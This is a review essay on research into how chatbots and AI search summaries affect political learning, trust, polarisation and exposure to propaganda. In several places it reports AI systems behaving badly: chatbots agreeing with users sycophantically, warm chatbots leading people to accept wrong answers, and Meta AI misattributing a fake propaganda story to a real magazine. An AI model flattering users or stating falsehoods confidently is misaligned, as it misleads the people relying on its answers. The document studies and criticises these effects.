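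The agreeable chatbot had larger effects than the neutral one. It nearly tripled the lean in people's queries, and its effect on attitudes fell just short of statistical significance. Its users did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one, although people noticed when a chatbot was biased against them. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so this comparison isn't strictly randomized. The comparison between the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots is randomized, and it showed a large difference in both queries and essays.

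A chatbot that disagreed with users barely changed the questions they asked. A company that wanted to broaden those questions would need to do more than make its chatbot disagree.

### Learning political facts

Later experiments measured what people learned. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research political issues with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

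Each participant rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They did this before and after researching two of the four topics. The other two served as a comparison, to estimate how much answers would have changed without research. On the researched topics, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot and search groups learned about the same amount.

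The results don't rule out a meaningful difference between chatbots and search. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have taught people anywhere from about a third less than search to about half more. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the range is too wide to show that the true difference is that small.

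Researching a topic also moved people slightly towards progressive positions, by about the same amount in both groups. The researchers found no sign that chatbots made people more extreme, but the test was weak because it counted only people whose opinion crossed the middle of the scale. Someone who went from agreeing to strongly agreeing would not count.

In follow-up experiments with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive, and neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This is surprising because similar instructions moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100 in the persuasion experiments. This may be partly because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. If it pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, the effects would partly cancel out in the average.

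Two other experiments found that chatbots can inform people. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people from nationally representative samples to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked them about US crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT and Google users learned similar amounts and were similarly confident in what they had learned, but ChatGPT users understood the material better.

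Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot called BallotBot for California's November 2024 referendums. It drew on the state's official voter guide, and the comparison group used a digital version of a traditional guide. BallotBot's users did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident. This is evidence against the prediction that chatbot users will feel sure of things they don't understand, at least when the chatbot works from one reliable document.

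The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the British study, concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". This seems fair for factual questions put to mainstream chatbots. But participants in the study were told what to research, and the chatbots they used could not search the web. Search engines now often show AI summaries, so the two groups would be less distinct today.

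The results also compare favorably with those for feeds, though the comparison is indirect. Stray and colleagues inserted stories from credible news outlets into people's feeds for months without making them better informed, while twenty minutes of deliberate research with either a chatbot or a search engine did make people better informed. The difference may depend more on whether people ask a question than on who writes the answer.

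### Depth of learning

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. According to Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026), people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice.

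Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that people who learned about a topic from a chatbot wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice than people who used web search. Other people then read the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on chatbot answers less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

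Melumad and Yun tested whether chatbots lead to shallower learning only because they provide less varied information than a set of web pages. They had 1,979 people type one query and then showed all of them the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overviews. Summaries led to shallower learning in both experiments. Adding live web links to a chatbot's answers did not prevent this, because people who already had a summary were not motivated to read the sources.

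Melumad attributes these results to the effort that search requires. A person who has to open, interpret and combine several pages builds a more detailed understanding than one who reads a finished answer. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. People who used ChatGPT for online research reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but went into less depth.

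Melumad and Yun mostly measured depth by what people said they had learned and how good their written advice was, neither of which tests knowledge. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so those with a ready answer had little reason to do more. Someone with a real garden might ask the chatbot more questions.

### Why both results can hold

Agreeing or disagreeing with a prepared statement takes less knowledge than explaining a subject. Suppose a woman reads a chatbot's short answer about vitamin D and colds. She will correctly disagree with a survey statement that the pills prevent most colds, but if a friend asks her for advice, she may only be able to say that the benefit is probably small. If she had read five web pages instead, she might also remember who took part in the trials, what doses they took and why the results differed. Her score in the British experiment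 would be the same either way, but her score in Melumad and Yun's would differ.

Effort may also matter. In the British experiment, people spent nearly as long with a chatbot (17.9 minutes) as with a search engine (19.8 minutes), but in the gardening experiment, ChatGPT users spent less time than Google users. People who save time with a chatbot may lose some depth unless they spend that time on further questions.

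*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) supports this explanation. The study analysed 397 political conversations between 152 people and a chatbot instructed to act as a tutor and not supply final answers. When the chatbot explained more, people's knowledge increased only to the extent that their own messages showed signs of reasoning, such as words about causes or doubts, but their confidence rose partly through the explanations alone. A long explanation can therefore make a passive reader feel better informed than she is. The study shows only associations, though, and people who reason more in their messages might learn more from any source.

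These experiments each lasted a single session, so they don't show how weeks of help affect people's own judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They did 21% better while discussing the items with an AI system, but by the fourth week their performance on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. Because the study was so small, this is only early evidence that help with checking facts can weaken people's ability to check them alone.

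### Trusting more and trusting correctly

How much people learn from a chatbot depends on which of its answers they believe. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and three people read them all:

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts nearly everything | 72 | 18 | 20% |
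| Doubts everything equally | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Doubts the wrong answers more | 64 | 8 | 11% |

The second reader accepts fewer wrong answers than the first, but she also accepts 24 fewer right ones, and the answers she accepts are no more likely to be right. Only the third reader is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Many experiments on trust measure only how much people believe, which doesn't distinguish the second reader from the third.

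In the largest experiment on trust in AI search, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, but some people saw it presented as AI search and others as ordinary search results. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

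On average, people trusted the same text less, and were less willing to share it, when they thought AI had produced it. The finding on trust is less secure than the one on sharing, because it was the only result whose significance level changed in one of the robustness checks. People with a college degree, people who had worked in technology and frequent AI users trusted AI search more than others did.

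Li and Aral also tested features that companies add to AI answers:

| Feature | Effect on trust in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | Higher, whether or not the links were valid |
| Colour marking passages of low confidence | Lower |
| Colours marking passages of both high and low confidence | Lower, but by less |
| A note that few users found the answer helpful, instead of many | Lower |
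| Google's explanation of how its AI search works | No change on average |

Most worryingly, broken and invented references raised trust in the answers as much as real ones did, so links did not help people judge which answers to trust. Links raised trust most among people without a college degree and people outside the technology industry.

The text was the same whether the links worked or not, so a broken link did not mean the answer was wrong. But a reader who can't find the source can't use it to check the answer, and that should lower her trust at least a little. Links did have one benefit, since people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answers. In ordinary use, however, people rarely open the links in AI summaries.

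Marking uncertain passages is meant to help people decide which parts of an answer to trust. In this experiment, it lowered trust in the whole answer, even when other passages were marked as reliable. Lower trust could still be an improvement if people mainly stopped believing the uncertain passages, but the researchers asked only about the whole answer. A company with purely commercial aims would respond to these results by adding links and leaving out the uncertainty markings.

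### Friendly wrong answers and the choice to check

An experiment in which every answer is wrong can show whether a feature makes people believe errors. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran such an experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

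McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found false answers more credible when the style was more conversational. The researchers think conversation weakens the common belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement, a belief that would have protected people in their experiment.

Liao and Sundar also varied how people could check an answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two groups had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer, which one group had to press and the other could ignore. A fourth group had no way to check. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it.

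The optional button leaves some doubt about cause and effect, because people who chose to press it may already have been suspicious. The compulsory button avoids that problem but would be tiresome in a product people use many times a day. The icon failed, whereas in Orchinik and Rand's experiments a short written warning roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect. Their warning explained how a chatbot might mislead, which probably gives people more to act on than an icon does.

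All the answers in Liao and Sundar's experiment were false, so any loss of trust counts as an improvement. A check that confirms true answers and exposes false ones should make people's trust more accurate, but an experiment would need to include some true answers to show this.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people continued to rely on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. A warmer chatbot made people agree more with its incorrect answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, so warmth may both produce more errors and make people more likely to believe them.

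People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate in Yazan and colleagues' study. This may be because a second chatbot's answer helps people notice the first one's mistakes, or because careful people are more likely to ask twice. Consulting a second chatbot would help less if both made the same mistakes. A "check this" button will also do little for the people who need it most, because they never check anything.

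### A model among other people's posts

People also see a model's answers alongside other people's opinions, as when Grok replies in a thread on X. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election.

Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they believed a political statement, read three short responses and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, two came from participants and one from a bot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers' software labelled the statement true or false for the bot and supplied relevant news articles. It also predicted each person's preferred news sources and style of argument, so that the bot could adapt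 its message.

Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 points with other participants alone. The bot influenced ratings even though it was only one of three voices and could not hold a conversation. Participants knew that a bot might take part, and 51% of the treatment group later said that one had, compared with 22% of the control group.

This measures movement towards the truth and not just trust, but the bot was always right, so people who simply deferred to the best-informed message would have looked as discerning as people who weighed the evidence. The experiment also had no unpersonalised bot, so it can't show how much the tailoring contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little to persuasion, which suggests that the facts accounted for most of the effect here too.

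After each statement, participants chose three of six accounts to follow. About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, including about 38% who followed it in all three rounds. The other 30% never did. These figures don't show strong approval, because people choosing at random would have followed the bot half of the time, and the published percentages imply that participants followed it between 49% and 60% of the time.

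Proma and colleagues also report that people in the treatment group followed more accurate human participants. The accounts they followed averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), compared with 2.02 in the control group. To make the groups comparable, the researchers left out the most accurate account that each person followed, which was the bot for those who followed it and the best of three humans for those in the control group.

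This calculation favours the treatment group. Suppose a control participant follows people who score 1, 2 and 3. Removing the best of them, who scores 1, leaves an average of 2.5. If a treatment participant follows the bot and two people who score 1 and 3, removing the bot leaves an average of 2, although she chose no more carefully. Part of the reported gap, perhaps a large part, could therefore come from the method. The evidence that one accurate message changed people's beliefs is much stronger than the evidence that it changed whom they listened to.

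The researchers warn that a malicious bot of the same design could spread falsehoods. To test that, researchers would have to give the bot some wrong answers and see whether people followed it less.

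## Tests of what chatbots and AI search summaries say

Testing chatbots' replies is faster and less expensive than running experiments on people. Many researchers have put a fixed list of questions to several systems, usually in different wordings or more than once, and sorted the replies by written rules. These tests measure what the systems write, not what readers come to believe. People who hope chatbots will bring views together assume that users who disagree with one another get much the same answer, and these tests can check that assumption.

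To test whether a chatbot favours adding vitamin D to milk, a researcher might word the question in ten ways and send each wording 20 times, because the replies are partly random. She would then score each reply +1 if it favours the policy, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is balanced. An average of zero could come from 200 balanced replies, or from 100 in favour and 100 against, in which case every reader gets a one-sided answer. The result also depends on the wordings she chooses, what she tells the chatbot about the user, and who or what scores the replies. When there are thousands of replies, another language model usually scores them.

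### The Financial Times analysis

In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the idea that chatbots move people towards moderate, expert-backed views. He used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society. They came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*

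No real users took part. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), explains that language models played the users. Half of them had instructions about what to believe, taken from the survey, and half did not. Each simulated user discussed political subjects with the leading chatbots, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated a new opinion:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

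On average, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved users towards the centre-left, while Grok moved them towards the centre-right. Grok therefore moved most people rightwards, but hardline conservatives back towards the middle. All four chatbots moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. This remained true when the chatbots knew the user's politics, and after Burn-Murdoch allowed for supporters of different parties using different chatbots. He also looked at conspiracy theories about rigged elections and about vaccines and autism. People who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe these theories, but the chatbots almost never endorsed them.

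### Which criticisms hold up

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, apparently the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the chatbots in those experiments were instructed to persuade. They moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, nearly a fifth of the distance from the middle to either end. The weight is therefore a fair guess for the minutes after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade. It is probably too high for an ordinary answer to a passing question, and it doesn't account for how quickly such effects fade.

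A more basic problem is that the formula almost guarantees moderation. Users on opposite sides come closer together even if the chatbot leans part of the way towards each of them, as with the two neighbours who disagreed about vitamin D. No chatbot can be more extreme than a user at the end of the scale, so hardliners can only stay put or move inwards, and the weight affects only how far they move.

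Real people can also move away from a position they dislike, which the formula rules out. The formula is built on an assumption about how people respond, and it would take an experiment on people to show whether they respond that way.

Two of Rosen-Birch's other objections are weaker. He writes that the analysis ignores sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that knew the user's politics. That test doesn't cover chatbots that remember months of a user's conversations, and Jain and colleagues found that such memory can make chatbots agree with users more. Rosen-Birch also doubts that language models change their minds as people do. They don't, but this matters less than it seems because Burn-Murdoch calculated the new opinions instead of asking the simulated users for them. The simulated users affected the results mainly through what they typed, which may have been tidier than what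 real people type.

The comparison with social media is also uneven, because there Burn-Murdoch measured the views of people who post, not how their posts affect readers.

In these tests, the leading chatbots took positions closer to the centre than hardliners do, even when they had information about a user's politics, and they rarely endorsed conspiracy theories. This finding is only about the chatbots' text. The size of the shift is an assumption, and the method can't support the headline claim that AI depolarises people.

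### Six models and a Swedish election

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked models for pieces of writing rather than opinions, since people more often want help with an essay or a post. They combined 97 policy proposals from three popular Swedish voter guides, and 10 of their own, with 77 writing tasks adapted from real requests to chatbots, such as a speech, a policy brief or an Instagram caption. Each combination came in three versions: a neutral one, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea.

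Six models each received 24,717 prompts, for a total of 148,302. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into six groups, from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals. The researchers had not yet finished checking its classifications against those of human coders.

To get a model's position on a proposal, they scored its texts from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) and took the average. For instance, Grok wrote 77 texts in reply to the neutral prompts about introducing a third legal gender. Eleven were entirely in favour, one was mostly in favour, 25 were balanced, 17 were mostly against, 20 were entirely against and three were refusals. Leaving out the refusals, its score was:

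(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) ÷ 74 ≈ −0.46

Grok's average was mildly negative, but more than a third of its texts presented only one side. Some of these were positive and others negative, depending on the task the user chose.

The next table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of each model's replies to neutral prompts fell into one group. The last column shows how closely each model's scores tracked those of the other five, where 1 would be a perfect match.

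| Model | Supportive | Balanced | No majority | Average correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 | 0.63 |

No model gave mostly opposing responses to any proposal, even though the proposals included leaving the European Union, taxing meat and allowing nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. One reason may be that the supposedly neutral prompts were slanted. The paper's example is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which calls only for arguments in favor.

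Because the models tend to argue for whatever the prompt proposes, their scores are hard to interpret as political views. For example, the five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
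| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

Grok may have scored higher on deportation, burqas and prison partly because it more readily writes one-sided text. That can't explain its answers on gender, which were conservative whether that meant supporting a proposal or opposing one. These answers and Grok's low correlation with the other models are good evidence that it differs from them politically, which is consistent with Burn-Murdoch's finding from American questions.

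### Whether the other five are in the middle

Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study has a reassuring headline, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues averaged the gaps between a model's score and a party's position on each of the 97 proposals from the voter guides. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest, with average gaps of 1.45 to 1.52 points, where the maximum is 4. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

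A model can be about equally far from every party without being moderate. The voter guides recorded only agreement or disagreement, so no party could score zero, and a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. A model that enthusiastically supported every proposal could also be about equally far from left and right, because the list mixes proposals from both. GPT's results look like the first case, with balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while DeepSeek's are closer to the second. Someone who asks DeepSeek for one speech on taxes is likely to get a partisan speech, even if its speeches on other subjects lean the other way.

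The models also wrote for either side when told to, following the positive prompts in 83% to 93% of cases and the negative ones in at least 97%. A shared default therefore moderates only people who don't tell the model which side to take.

Each prompt arrived without any earlier conversation. The Chalmers researchers plan to study the effect of a user's history next.

### How a moderate answer can be slanted or wrong

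A political staffer asked a chatbot whether to introduce a rule making wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. When the prompt described the pause as an existing policy that the staffer was considering repealing, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the trade-off in each dilemma from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and at each step they presented the plan once as new and once as already existing, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of existing plans and about 34% of new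 ones.

The researchers also report that the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5 (0.70 ÷ 0.30 is 2.33, and 0.34 ÷ 0.66 is 0.52). The larger figure probably comes from comparing answers within each scenario. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so the tendency to favour existing plans seems to be common to all of them. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of it.

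A careful adviser might favour existing rules a little, because changing them takes work and upsets people's plans, but doubling the rate of approval is more than those reasons justify. The bias also means that chatbots might increase agreement within each country without bringing countries closer together. If one country has the turbine pause and its neighbour does not, chatbots will tend to tell people in the first to keep it and people in the second not to adopt it.

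Language models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas, even when acting would help more people, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change their advice. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports a test of four chatbots on nine environmental issues. The chatbots consistently proposed small adjustments, and stressed what governments should do while playing down the role of businesses and investors. Such answers sound moderate, but they take a position on how much should change and who should be responsible for it.

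On questions of fact, an answer is not more likely to be right because it falls between two opposing views. If one person thinks vaccines cause autism and another thinks they don't, an answer halfway between them is false. Burn-Murdoch describes chatbots as both moderate and aligned with experts, but they did well on conspiracy theories because they did not take a middle position. A scoring system that rewards balance would have given them lower scores.

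### False stories from foreign governments

A test with known right answers avoids some of these difficulties. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

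In an NPR test, chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). A reply counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was muddled. Chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages (15%).

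A search page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link among ten was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. This lenient standard makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, and the total does not show how many of the 18 failures it produced. The sample was also small: each story accounted for eight of the 120 search pages, so one awkward story could have produced most of the gap.

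AI search summaries did worse than either. They debunked most of the stories but failed outright more often than ordinary search pages did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually got them right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. A general finding about "AI answers" would hide this difference. Google objected that many of the failed replies still gave useful context and links, and that questions like these are rare.

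Some muddled replies give a false answer in a cautious tone. When NPR and NewsGuard asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. *Le Point* had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

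These results look better than earlier ones. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated, a third of the time, claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites. The tests used different questions and scoring, so the figures cannot be used to measure how much chatbots have improved.

Accuracy also varies by chatbot and language. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves a reader uninformed but does not mislead her. In another test, NewsGuard put the same claims to 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin and found that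 they were far more likely to give the false version in Mandarin. Two people can therefore get different accounts from the same chatbot without either revealing any political views.

Models reject a false story more often when somebody has already corrected it. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of the rest. If fact-checkers lose readers and income to chatbots, they will publish fewer corrections for the chatbots to find.

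### Which sites the answers rely on

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the sources behind AI answers and search results. They sent 11,000 real search queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They collected GPT-4o-mini's answers both with and without web search.

| | Google Search | Google AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
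|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of sources | 9 to 10 | 7, when a summary appeared | 3 |
| Citations from social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Citations from encyclopaedias and reference sites | About 10% | About 10% | 27.3% |
| Citations from news sites | About 2% | About 2% | 7.2% |

Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three systems. The hundred sites that AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with Google Search's top hundred, while GPT-4o-mini's overlapped by only about 25%. The paper's title refers to the possibility that people who ask the same question on different systems get answers from different parts of the web without knowing it. Unlike a filter bubble, which depends on what a system knows about the user, an answer bubble depends only on which system the person uses.

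Shopping questions show a similar pattern. *Navigating the Shift*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, found that social media and forums supplied 34% of Google's sources on consumer electronics, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. This fits Dan Williams's view that language models return influence to established sources. It also means the models leave out some of the places where ordinary people describe their own experience, such as forums where patients discuss a drug's side effects.

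The companies' own interests may also affect which sources AI systems retrieve. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. The two AI systems were significantly more likely than ordinary search to retrieve content that Google owns, and less likely to retrieve popular sites and those of governments and universities.

### More sites, similar content

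Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked whether using a wider range of sources gives people a wider range of information. They sent 4,706 queries to Google Search and five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. Of the sites that AI Overviews used, 53% were missing from Google's first ten results and 27% from the first hundred.

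Yet the AI answers did not cover more ideas than ordinary search results. The researchers used a language model to list the main ideas that came up for each query, then counted how many each system mentioned. Google's first ten results covered 78% of the ideas on average, and the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. Ordinary search covered more on vague or ambiguous queries. A long list of unusual sources is therefore weak evidence that an answer contains unusual information.

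AI answers also hid disagreement. Kirsten and colleagues tested Google and AI systems on questions that can be answered with a yes, a no or something mixed. All ten Google results gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of the questions. The AI systems gave one answer each time, and in 74% of cases it was a plain yes or no. The 16% may be too low, because the researchers coded only the titles and short extracts of the Google results, and an extract that doesn't address the question could look like disagreement. The disagreeing pages may also have been wrong, but a reader of the AI answer would not learn that they existed.

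When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, between 9% and 27% of the answers switched category, even with the systems' randomness set as low as possible. Some of these switches may be errors by the model that sorted the answers. In one real switch, an AI Overview first correctly stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then five minutes later stated that it does. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get opposite answers and disagree for reasons unrelated to politics or flattery.

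### How faithfully answers use their sources

NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and few were made up. A 2023 audit cited by Huang and colleagues found that sources fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that four AI search engines wrote. The two studies used different methods, but AI search summaries have probably become more faithful to their sources.

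Some unsupported material comes from what the model learned in training. In a test reported in *Navigating the Shift*, GPT-4o ranked products using retrieved web pages, and 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the retrieved passages. A reader who follows the links will not find evidence for those names.

An accurate answer can also represent its sources unevenly. Huang and colleagues split 1,100 answers from each system into single factual statements and used another model to estimate how well each cited page matched them. AI Overviews drew on social media and forum pages 22 percentage points less than on the average source for the same answer, on pages with a negative tone 14 points less, and on Wikipedia 5 points more. A Reddit thread among the links may therefore have contributed almost nothing to the answer. Relying less on threads can be reasonable, since they contain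 fewer checkable facts than encyclopaedias, but it makes the list of links look more varied than the answer is.

Huang and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews, than in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search. They write that confident language survived, but in their figures words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, by roughly 30% with search and 50% in AI Overviews. Cautious words declined only somewhat more than confident ones, so the balance shifted toward confidence much less than the 60% figure suggests.

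They also compared one system's answers with another's, not with the source pages. A model that has just read five pages on when a bridge opened has less reason to write "perhaps" than one working from memory. To find out whether AI answers remove doubts that their sources express, researchers would have to count the hedges in the sources too. Five pages on vitamin D that each call the benefit uncertain would make a good test.

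## Records and surveys of how people use chatbots and feeds

Surveys and collections of real conversations show roughly how many people read chatbots' answers and what they ask about, which tests of those answers don't show. Far more people get news from feeds than from chatbots. Politics comes up in only a small share of chatbot conversations, usually because someone wants help with it.

### How many people get news from each

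Every year the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveys about 2,000 people in each of dozens of countries and territories. In 2026, for the first time, more respondents got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or from news organisations' own sites and apps (51%), according to the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The share who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%. It doubled to 14% in South Korea but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain's share, 4%, was the lowest of the 48 markets.

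Americans use chatbots much more to search for information and to do their jobs than to get news. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About four in ten search for information with chatbots and 38% of employed adults use them at work, but only 13% use them for news. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024.

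The next table compares feeds and chatbots as sources of news. The American figures on frequency come from Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) for social media and *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, based on a Pew survey a year older, for chatbots. In December 2025, Pew asked people where they turn first when news breaks, and PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026) reports that survey's figure for social media.

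| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of news (48 markets) | 30% | 1% |
| Get news there often (US) | 26% | 2% |
| Get news there often or sometimes (US) | 59% | 9% |
| Turn there first for breaking news (US) | 19% | 1% |
| Trust the news there (48 markets) | 22% | 20% |

Small changes in a question can move these numbers a lot. In August 2025, 9% of Americans said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16% said they did so rarely, for a total of 25%. Six months later, when the question was what people use chatbots for, 13% chose news. Some of the differences may reflect growth, but someone who once asked a chatbot how a new tariff would affect car prices could reasonably answer any of these questions either way.

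These figures all exclude AI search summaries, which 60% of Americans say they read. Another 10% aren't sure whether they do. More Americans therefore read a language model's text above their search results than use a chatbot, and many of them would truthfully say they never get news from a chatbot. However, Google keeps its summaries off most searches for breaking news.

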